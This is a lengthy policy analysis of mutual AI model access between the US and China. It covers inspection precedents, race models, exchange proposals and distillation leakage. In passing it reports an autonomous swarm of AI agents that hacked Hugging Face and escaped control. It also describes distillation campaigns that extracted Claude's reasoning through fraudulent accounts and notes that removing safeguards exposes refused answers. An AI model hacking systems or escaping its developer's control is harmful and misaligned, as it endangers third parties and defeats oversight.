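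The Soviet leaders also changed their minds about how much they had to lose. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors would see the weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe, which he called "all that shame". The politicians outvoted him. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that the resistance had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Coe and Vaynman take Shevardnadze to mean weaknesses that threatened some Soviet leaders' positions more than the country's defence.

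This episode weakens the trailing state's case somewhat. Some of what a government protects as a security secret may only embarrass the people in charge of it. A Chinese laboratory that had exaggerated its progress to Beijing would have the same motive for keeping evaluators out.

### A technology with many uses

Inspections expose more when the same technology serves many civilian and military purposes. Nuclear inspections expose comparatively little. Outsiders have to enter a uranium enrichment plant to judge its purpose, because a plant that supplies power stations can also supply bombs. But the plant is separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors there learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors might steal civilian nuclear technology, but they raised no wider military objection. Many states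 accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following year.

Arms control was much harder for satellites. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, so only close inspection could show the spacecraft's purpose. Satellites also served navigation, intelligence, targeting and commerce, and inspectors would have learned about all of these uses. The superpowers held three rounds of talks on limiting anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, and every round failed.

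The same general-purpose AI model can help a bank's programmers, an intelligence analyst or a hacking unit, and nothing in its weights marks it as military. Anyone who finds a flaw in the model has found it in every office, factory or military unit that uses it. If American evaluators examined a Chinese model shortly before ministries and banks adopted it, American agencies would have a head start in attacking those institutions.

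But a model is easier to isolate than a satellite. Evaluators can test a copy away from the people who use it. They would learn about the model's flaws but not how the Chinese army uses it.

### Who has the better evaluators

Equal access is worth more to the side that is better at using it. With the same number of queries, a more skilled team can learn much more, because it has private tests that the developer has not prepared for and knows how to get a model to perform at its best.

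Quite different bodies represent the United States and China among the world's AI safety institutes. The American body, CAISI, tested DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3. The Chinese body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), was launched in February 2025.

| | CAISI | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A government testing body | A network of universities, laboratories and think tanks |
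| Who tests models | Its own staff | Some of its members, separately |
| Ties to developers at home | Voluntary testing agreements with five leading companies | Good relations, but less involvement inside the laboratories |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found in mid-2025 that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. It did not appear to be set up to test models itself. Some of its members did test models, although Singer and colleagues could not always tell how good the tests were. One of these members, a research institute called the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), published ratings for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. It rated two as high risk and nine as medium risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI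 Safety Evaluations* noted that CAICT anonymised most of its results.

China has put more effort into testing since then. The Beijing government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026) announced a new centre in the capital in March. On June 29, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for better rules on testing and certification. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) interpreted this as preparation for controls on model releases. CnAISDA held an evaluation workshop in Shanghai in July. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Yao presented Tsinghua University's work on automated testing of frontier models at the workshop.

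Some of this work would be of limited use for judging a rival's strength. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that an institute under the industry ministry was recruiting companies to help build a new set of tests for content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. An evaluator who tests whether a chatbot produces forbidden content learns little about whether a foreign model could break into a power grid.

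In mid-2026 China still had no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Its technical institutes also seemed to lack the links with security agencies needed to test models under classified conditions. American nuclear security officials have tested Anthropic's models this way since April 2024. But the American advantage depends on politics. The White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days in April, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing evaluations, though its results on Kimi K3 came out in July.

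Comparing public bodies also understates China's ability to test American models, because engineers who can train a model close to the frontier can also test one. Beijing could make up much of the difference by sending these engineers as its evaluators, but they are also the people best able to copy American techniques. If Washington insisted on excluding them, China would learn fewer of those techniques but would also get less assurance.

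### What Chinese experts ask for

Chinese experts who write about the official dialogue ask for equal standing and do not usually present China as the weaker party. In May 2026, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai set out three principles for cooperation, which are summarised in the AI Safety in China newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The first is reciprocity. She wants the two countries to exchange incident reports, evaluation methods and experience of red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults). But she says China would not accept "being folded passively into" systems of risk assessment or technology review that the United States had defined alone. The other two principles are to limit the talks to high-risk matters and to include developing countries.

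Reciprocity in Cai's sense is about who writes the rules and whether they bind both sides. An agreement could fully meet this standard and still be unequal in value. The United States might learn more per query because its evaluators are better, or China might gain more because it would be querying stronger models.

Other Chinese writers worry about how Washington uses its findings. In September the Chinese journal *Wenhua Zongheng* translated a report on the dangers of Chinese AI in which an American think tank urged the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. The editors' introduction appeared on the business site Huxiu under the headline *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), which describes the report as a rare admission by American hawks that they are losing on two fronts. The editors argued that such claims about security threats ultimately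 serve to lobby the American government to suppress China. Readers who share this suspicion would expect Washington to use findings from model access against China too.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that findings about AI have already led to restrictions on both sides. After the release of Kimi K3, she wrote, Americans argued over whether Chinese companies had distilled American models, and Treasury Secretary Bessent floated sanctions. In China, the national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. Xiao fears that more exchanges like this could undermine the dialogue. She also criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda.

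Her proposals involve much less exposure than mutual model access. She suggests a joint technical working group that meets regularly, common expectations for testing before release, and meetings in third countries where experts could disagree without getting themselves or their institutions into trouble. AI Safety in China described a similar proposal for shared evaluation tools and testing platforms from the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led body close to the country's internet regulator.

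Some Chinese researchers do want access to models. According to Asia Society, they argue that nobody can properly assess a system's safety without it. Asia Society warned that Washington could easily mistake this for an attempt to obtain American technology. Like the request for Mythos, the argument suggests that at least some Chinese experts think the benefits of access outweigh the risks. But asking to see American models is easier than opening Chinese ones, so it does not show what Beijing would offer in return.

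### What is left to hide

China has little left to hide about the models it has already published. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in late July, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* noted, so any government can run the model. UK AISI and CAISI have also published the results of their cyber tests, which show where Kimi K3 is weak.

Beijing may have less to lose than the argument assumes even from an inspection of its unreleased models. InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), a Ukrainian report, quoted Trump's adviser David Sacks as saying that the American lead is even bigger once you count what is still in the laboratories. If he is right, an inspection would only confirm his view. But Beijing would lose bargaining power if the inspection showed that Washington had overestimated Chinese laboratories, and Washington might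 tighten controls if it found that it had underestimated them. In both cases, China could no longer choose when its rival found out.

Companies' own safety testing is also largely hidden. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarised a review of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. Only 31 had a published safety result that the reviewers could match to a specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch. The companies may have tested more models privately. Outsiders can test models with public weights themselves, so the missing results mainly conceal how careful the developers are.

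The secrets that an adversary could exploit most easily concern computing power and training. People at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July told the Asia Society that developers spend engineering time adapting their models to Chinese chips, and several argued that American restrictions also leave laboratories with fewer resources for safety testing (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). If American officials knew exactly how severe these shortages were, they would have a clearer idea of how to worsen them. But a finished model's weights may show only how large it is and how much computing it needs to run, not which chips the developer used or where it got them. An agreement that covered finished models but excluded data centres and training records would therefore leave most of these shortages hidden.

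## The case that both states gain from knowing more

American supporters of talks with Beijing tend to emphasize what exchanging information could help both states avoid. Each would face fewer surprises, and neither would rush because it wrongly believed its rival was ahead. Each also has a stake in the safety of the other's models, because a model that escapes its developer's control can do damage abroad. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) notes that in July 2026 an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Chinese officials have good reason to want to know how that happened.

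Such gains can be worth having even if they are unequal. Suppose an exchange brought the United States 2 units of benefit and China 5. A US government that counted only its own gain would accept, but one that also subtracted a fraction *w* of China's gain would value the exchange at 2 − 5*w* and refuse if *w* exceeded 0.4. Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose all AI arms control, in effect set *w* at 1. Supporters of an exchange think *w* is close to zero for some kinds of information, such as how to keep a model under control, because the United States also benefits when China learns it.

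### What American supporters would exchange

Some supporters value talks mainly as a source of intelligence. Jeannette Chu, senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society event in July 2026 that talks are how Washington gets "visibility into where China is going". She also warned against losing the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This remark fits badly with the idea of mutual gain, since Coe and Vaynman think states refuse inspections out of fear that the inspecting side will use what it sees.

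Treasury Secretary Bessent's proposed incident notices are narrower. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the notices would require both sides only to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. But direct lines between the two countries have not always worked. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

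*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings Institution, 2026) proposes that technical experts from both governments meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks. MacCarthy and Schonander insist that the meetings should not be negotiations, so each side would choose what to share and neither would adopt a safeguard only because the other had. Their example is the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each country had its own reasons for that policy and would have kept it whatever the other did.

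The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) goes further and calls for both countries to publish their latest research on alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend) and on control. The think tank believes the United States might gain from publishing even if China did not, because Chinese developers could build the methods into the open-weight models that people use around the world. It also argues that the Chinese Communist Party has a selfish reason to listen, since a rogue American model that caused chaos in China could threaten the party's rule.

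RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is the most cautious of these proposals and recommends staying away from technical matters. It adds that the United States could learn something too, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting.

| Proposal | What the two states would exchange | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
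| Bessent | Notices of serious AI incidents | None |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Testing protocols, red-teaming methods, ways to reduce risks | Chinese access to American models is off the agenda |
| Center for American Progress | Urgent warnings, research on alignment and control | None, but a working group would explore a Chinese idea of "joint testing" |
| RAND | Risk management frameworks, danger thresholds, experience with incident reporting | None |

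Of the four proposals, only the Brookings one would clearly exchange test methods, and none would open any models. MacCarthy and Schonander concede that Chinese institutions could use American models to defend their networks, but they agree with the analyst Paul Triolo that such access is "politically radioactive". "Joint testing" comes closest to mutual model access, but the Center for American Progress would first want to find out what Beijing means by it and consult American allies.

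Even the Brookings proposal carries some of the risk that worries the leading state, because it is a form of evaluation, and Bucknall and colleagues rated evaluations as more challenging.

### When knowing a rival's strength calms a race

The claim that states race less when they know more has a theory behind it, and the theory supports it only under certain conditions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state *i* has a research capability xᵢ and chooses a level of safety sᵢ between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is kᵢ = xᵢ − sᵢ. It wins with probability

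P(i wins) = e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ)).

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. When *m* is near zero, the outcome of the race is almost random, and when *m* is very large, a state with even a slight edge in performance is certain to win.

The winner then uses the technology. With probability sᵢ it works, and otherwise a disaster strikes both states. A state receives 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely. The number η stands for enmity, or how much a state minds losing. Each state therefore maximises

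sᵢ P(i wins) + (1 − η) sⱼ P(j wins).

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public. Secrecy is dangerous because a weak state guesses that it is probably behind and cuts corners on safety. When capabilities are public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, since the one behind has little chance of catching up and the leader can be careful with little risk of losing, but states that discover they are close cut safety drastically, because a small sacrifice could decide the race.

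When *m* is very large, a leader with a capability gap of Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity (η) is 0.9 and the gap is 0.09, the leader's safety is 0.1, so its technology has a 90 percent chance of causing a disaster. That chance falls to 50 percent with a gap of 0.45 and to zero with a gap of 0.9 or more. In one worked example with the same enmity, public information is the safer condition when *m* is below 6 and the more dangerous one when *m* is above 6. At *m* = 6, a state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time.

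Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one and when states are confident of quick progress, and frontier AI fits both conditions fairly well. If they are right, the effect of an exchange depends on what the evaluators find. Both governments might relax if the evaluators confirmed CAISI's estimate that China was eight months behind, but could become less careful if the evaluators found that the two countries were almost level, as DeepSeek's own figures suggested.

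The missile gap is the best historical example for supporters of openness. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Inspectors could have exposed the boast much sooner. But the mistake was at most part of the reason for the build-up, because the United States kept building after it learned it was ahead and had built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

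The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 showed the opposite, that revealing progress can set off a race. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but after Sputnik the United States rushed to catch up and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race, partly because its rivals did not know how far it had got.

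*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which Trager co-wrote, adds further conditions by modelling states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard holds off deploying unless it catches up with the leader. When they are bitter enemies, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version. That result casts some doubt on both Anthropic's hope that a larger American lead would make AI safer and the hope that China would relax on learning how far behind it was.

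A state could also learn from access what is technically possible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leader and a laggard deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. When both are confident that it can be built, the laggard becomes desperate and the leader self-confident. Moderate doubt leaves more room for a pause, because neither side is sure that there is a race to win. A Chinese evaluator who spent a week with an impressive unreleased American model might come away more confident that superintelligence can be built, which could make a pause less likely.

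### Making hidden progress visible

The strongest theoretical support for looking at unreleased models comes from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). The paper models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster may occur that permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β, where α is larger than β.

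The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, which means keeping level with the safety threshold. Their choice depends on λ, a measure of how much disaster risk a race would bring:

- if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the danger is too small to hold the firms back, and they cannot sustain joint pacing
- if λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can sustain itself
- if λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can sustain itself, and a firm whose rival always races would do better to slow down for a while

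These results assume that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then let a firm keep a model hidden for a time *L* before release. A firm that secretly abandons restraint can develop at full speed for that long before its rival responds, which gives it a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. If safety advances at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5) and models stay hidden for six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed development. In the middle range of risk, pacing generally survives only if *L* is below a critical length. Above that length, the lead from cheating is worth more than continued restraint.

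Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress early, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) track it from within. They developed their analysis for companies but think it might also apply to the United States and China. The evaluator would need to report how capable the internal models were but not how the developer had built them, so it would disclose much less than full white-box access would. But it would have to see every advanced model, not only those the state chose to show.

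Visibility makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. When progress is hidden even briefly, the firms may still end up racing, since neither would stop alone. The result about hidden models also assumes that the two firms start out equal. In the main version of the model, when one firm is ahead, restraint requires the leader to stop at some point and wait while the other races to catch up. If safety is too far behind, the leader prefers to race forever. An American official who regards the lead as the country's main protection would find waiting for the other side to catch up a poor bargain.

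*Racing to Ruin*, a second paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), treats trust separately. In its model, a firm that stops developing cannot start again, and disaster risk ends once both firms have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both will stop by a certain point, provided that the risk of further progress eventually outweighs its rewards. If the news arrives too slowly, both could also race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped first would stand still while its rival, unaware, went on gaining profit and adding risk.

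Trust in this model is a firm's belief that its rival is rational and not of a type that never stops. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster, and when it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. In between, they may stop at once or never stop. Somewhat faster news about the rival can then make things worse, because a firm that would otherwise have stopped unconditionally now prefers to wait until it sees its rival stop. If both wait, neither stops. Still faster news restores the early stop, because a firm that stops can count on its rival to respond quickly. Transparency and trust therefore reinforce each other under some conditions, but under others more transparency undoes what trust had achieved.

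On September 8, Bessent said of a halt to AI development, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If both governments firmly believe the other won't pause, they are in the low-trust range. Access to models would not be enough to change that belief, because testing a model shows what it can do that day, while the outcome in *Racing to Ruin* depends on whether the rival has stopped building the next one.

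### An experiment on falling behind

The theories disagree about how a trailing state will react to its position, and there is little direct evidence. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them. Each participant played a company developing a technology. In every round, each chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more. A race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an average length of nine. Whoever had gone further won a prize of 100 units.

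Participants who won or tied risked losing everything if they had chosen Unsafe. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had done so, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The analysis covered 2,888 decisions that 338 people from 172 pairs made from the second round onward.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses, and the results supported neither. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, to predict their choices, and it did not.

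The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. Among participants who had just played Safe against a Safe rival, each step of disadvantage raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 percent, which is barely significant (p = 0.048). When participants' first-round choices are left out, the estimate falls to about 27 percent and is no longer significant (p = 0.113). Among those who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the coefficients have the opposite sign, meaning those further ahead were somewhat more likely to play Unsafe again. Given these results, "falling behind drives unsafe development" is too strong a summary.

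The rival's behaviour was a better predictor. When a participant was level with the rival and had just played Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were 80 to 90 percent higher after seeing the rival play Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that this association may not be causal, since each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

The experiment cannot support the conclusion that Washington should hide the size of its lead from Beijing. Every participant could see both positions throughout, so there is no comparison with players who lacked this information. The gaps were also small, growing by at most half a step per round, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a state to give up when the gap is too wide to close. Beijing already knows that it trails. From an exchange it would learn by how much, which could be more or less than it had assumed.

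The result about rivals' behaviour is more useful for designing an exchange. If people copy a rival's carelessness, governments may do so too. Each side would then gain more from showing how it tests and contains its models than from showing how capable they are. But this works only if both have something reassuring to show. A Chinese team that learned how OpenAI's agents had escaped might conclude that its rival was cutting corners and that it had to do the same.

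### Giving away the locks

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It asked for no technique of equal value in return, but it still gained, because an accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war that neither government wanted. As Bucknall and colleagues point out, the early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

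The case shows that a leader can benefit from an entirely one-sided transfer, but it depended on conditions that do not always hold. RAND notes that American and Soviet experts already had a history of contact, and that the lack of such a history hindered similar help for China and Pakistan. American officials also feared that if Pakistan had better control over its weapons, it would keep them readier to fire, which could increase the overall danger. Similarly, an army might be tempted to use a safer AI model in places where it would otherwise have trusted only people.

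AI safety methods are also harder to separate from the technology they make safe. RAND's examples include training a model on human ratings of its answers, which can instil Communist Party ideology as easily as any other values. Scientists study the inner workings of models largely for safety, but in a few cases this research has inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to Chinese developers because they are short of advanced chips. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most such techniques anyway, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up.

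The locks are therefore a good precedent for publishing selected control methods, as the Center for American Progress proposes. They are a weaker precedent for mutual model access, because the United States explained a lock to Soviet experts without having to let them examine an American warhead.

### Where the three views part

People who defend the leader's interests, the trailing state's interests or the mutual benefits could agree about most of this and still disagree about an exchange. Much depends on how much evaluators learn from access. If a limited test can show how dangerous a model is without revealing how its developer built it, supporters of talks could add such tests to their proposals at little risk. If evaluators cannot avoid learning more than that, RAND's caution about technical cooperation applies to almost any form of access.

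They also disagree about how much harm a leak would do. A warning about a dangerous model is worth losing a technique that the rival would have found within weeks, but it may not be worth losing one that keeps the rival half a year behind. China would have to make a similar judgment about revealing its own weaknesses.

If one side would still lose, the other might be able to compensate it. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep such bargains out of the official dialogue, so they have nothing to offer a state that expects to lose by opening its models.

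## How much capability leaks through each depth of access

Distillation requires only a model's answers. Deeper access provides better training material, and an evaluator with a copy of the weights doesn't need to train anything. Most of the public evidence on how much leaks at each depth comes from accusations against companies and experiments on small models.

### From answers to capability

Distillation involves a teacher, the model that supplies the answers, and a student, the model that learns from them. The student's developer writes a large set of prompts, sends them to the teacher and saves the replies. The developer then trains the student to predict each reply one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. For a prompt *x* and a reply consisting of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

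L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote next. The loss is high when the teacher's choices surprise the student. After thousands of examples the student predicts the teacher's wording well, and its own answers start to resemble the teacher's.

Reasoning traces usually teach more than final answers because they contain the steps as well as the result. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a school problem about how far a man drives in nine years if he drives 37,000 miles every four months. The answer is 999,000 miles. A student model trained on that number alone has only a few tokens to learn from, and none of them shows the method. The trace shows that a year has three four-month periods, which makes 111,000 miles a year, and that multiplying by nine gives the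 total. The student model can use the same steps on other problems.

A developer can also use a strong model as a teacher without copying its wording. The teacher can grade the student's own attempts, so that training rewards the better ones, or it can write thousands of practice tasks. Both are used in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error.

The first answers probably teach the student most. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, assume that a student trained on *n* tokens reaches the quality

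g(n) = q_max − k/nᵗ,

where q_max is a ceiling somewhat below the teacher's quality, *k* is larger when training is less efficient, and *t* lies between 0 and 1. If *t* is 0.5, the student needs four times as many tokens to halve its distance from the ceiling. Sen and colleagues based this curve on studies of ordinary training and did not measure distillation itself. The ceiling is also an assumption, and it may not hold for a student that goes on to learn by trial and error. If the curve is roughly right, a limit on access has to be very tight to prevent most of the gain.

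### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) is the most detailed company account of covert distillation. According to Anthropic, three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
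| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Two of the campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have produced them. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

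Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and other traces. But its account covers only what the companies took, not how much their models improved. Anthropic asserts that the companies' progress depends in significant part on American models. To show this, it would have to compare a model trained with Claude's answers to a similar one trained without them, which only the Chinese companies could easily do. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions against the three companies, but accepts that outsiders can hardly measure the gain from any one campaign.

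DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax do not appear to have answered the accusation publicly, and InternetUA reported in July that the Chinese companies had not yet responded. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a still larger campaign, and Alibaba did not reply to a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

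The Chinese government has answered instead. After the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said that the American accusations lacked any evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). In September the ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). Even if American companies have distilled Chinese models, that does not settle whether Moonshot trained on Claude's answers.

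The ministry's September statement was a reply to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies named six Chinese companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. They said it had made development much faster and cheaper, but gave no figures for the time saved. They also listed GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, seven months after R1 came out.

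Kimi K3 is the best case for studying the effect on a finished model. The three agencies say that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on September 30. But Fable 5 had been on general sale for only about two and a half weeks when Kimi K3 came out, so its answers could probably have shaped only the last stages of training. Researchers interviewed in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence for the charge and to Kimi K3's technical innovations.

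*On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* takes a position between the two, treating distillation from Claude as clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it. It notes that Kimi K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's capability index lies exactly on the Chinese trend line. This is fair evidence against a sudden jump from Fable 5's answers, but it can't exclude a steady contribution from distillation over several years, because that would already be part of the trend. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has argued that abilities acquired through distillation may not last once American companies get better at blocking it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

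### What traces add in an experiment

Allouah and colleagues measured what the February account could not, though on a much smaller scale. They trained copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on about 5,000 problems each from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and MATH, a collection of harder competition problems. Some copies learned only from questions and final answers, while others also learned from the reasoning of one of three commercial models. The table gives the percentage of new problems that each copy solved.

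| What the student learned from | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 | 14.8 |

Adding reasoning traces to final answers in the training data raised student models' scores on GSM8K by 48 to 51 percentage points. On MATH, the traces added one to five points, and final answers accounted for most of the improvement. The MATH competition problems may have been too hard for such a small student model to follow. These results therefore don't show that traces always leak far more capability than answers.

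The GSM8K figures probably exaggerate how much mathematics the students learned. A model that solves less than one percent of school problems may be failing partly because it does not know how to write out a complete answer, a skill it can learn from a few examples. Chinese laboratories would also train far larger students that already have most of the teacher's skills. Such a student could learn more from a difficult trace but would have less left to learn from an easy one, so these percentages are a poor guide to how many months of progress a real leak would provide.

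The commercial models in the experiment returned only summaries of their reasoning, because their developers keep the full traces private. The summaries were still enough to take the student models past 50 percent on GSM8K. A host that shared summaries instead of full traces under an access agreement would reduce the leak but could not count on stopping it.

### Token probabilities, fine-tuning and weights

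Token probabilities show how likely a model was to choose each possible next word. Suppose a model gives three words probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. A written answer contains only the word it chose, so an evaluator would have to repeat the query about 96 times to estimate the 60 percent figure with a standard error of five percentage points. An interface that returns probabilities gives that figure in one query, so a student model can learn more from each query allowed under a cap.

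Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, note that token probabilities carry more signal than text alone and that many developers have restricted them for this reason. They argue that leakage depends on the number of queries, the number of different prompts, and what the interface allows. In their experiments, a small change to the interface undid most of the protection from one defence. Negotiators who agreed on a number of queries but left the interface to the engineers could therefore face very different leakage from what they expected.

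There is less evidence about fine-tuning. An evaluator could use it to get answers that the model normally refuses to give, then train a student model on them. Turning off the safeguards has the same effect. The covert campaigns reached only versions of Claude with safeguards on, so in the fields that governments most want to test, such as cyber attacks, an official query without safeguards would be more dangerous than a covert one.

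An evaluator with a copy of the weights can produce unlimited training data with full token probabilities, and the host cannot monitor or cap this. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* mentions fine-tuning, distillation and closer study as uses of public weights. Lambert suggests in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that open models may be easier to distil from because developers can modify them. Weights also reveal some technique, such as the model's internal design. China's shortage of advanced chips would limit how many copies of an American model it could run, but each copy would be as capable as the original.

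If the evaluators study the weights on the host's premises, how much capability leaks depends on how much data they can take out. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Guards and network controls have a reasonable chance of stopping a transfer of that size. But 150,000 written answers, as many as DeepSeek collected, come to only 1.5 gigabytes at 10 kilobytes each. A limit on outgoing data that protects the weights could easily let that much through.

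### Counting queries

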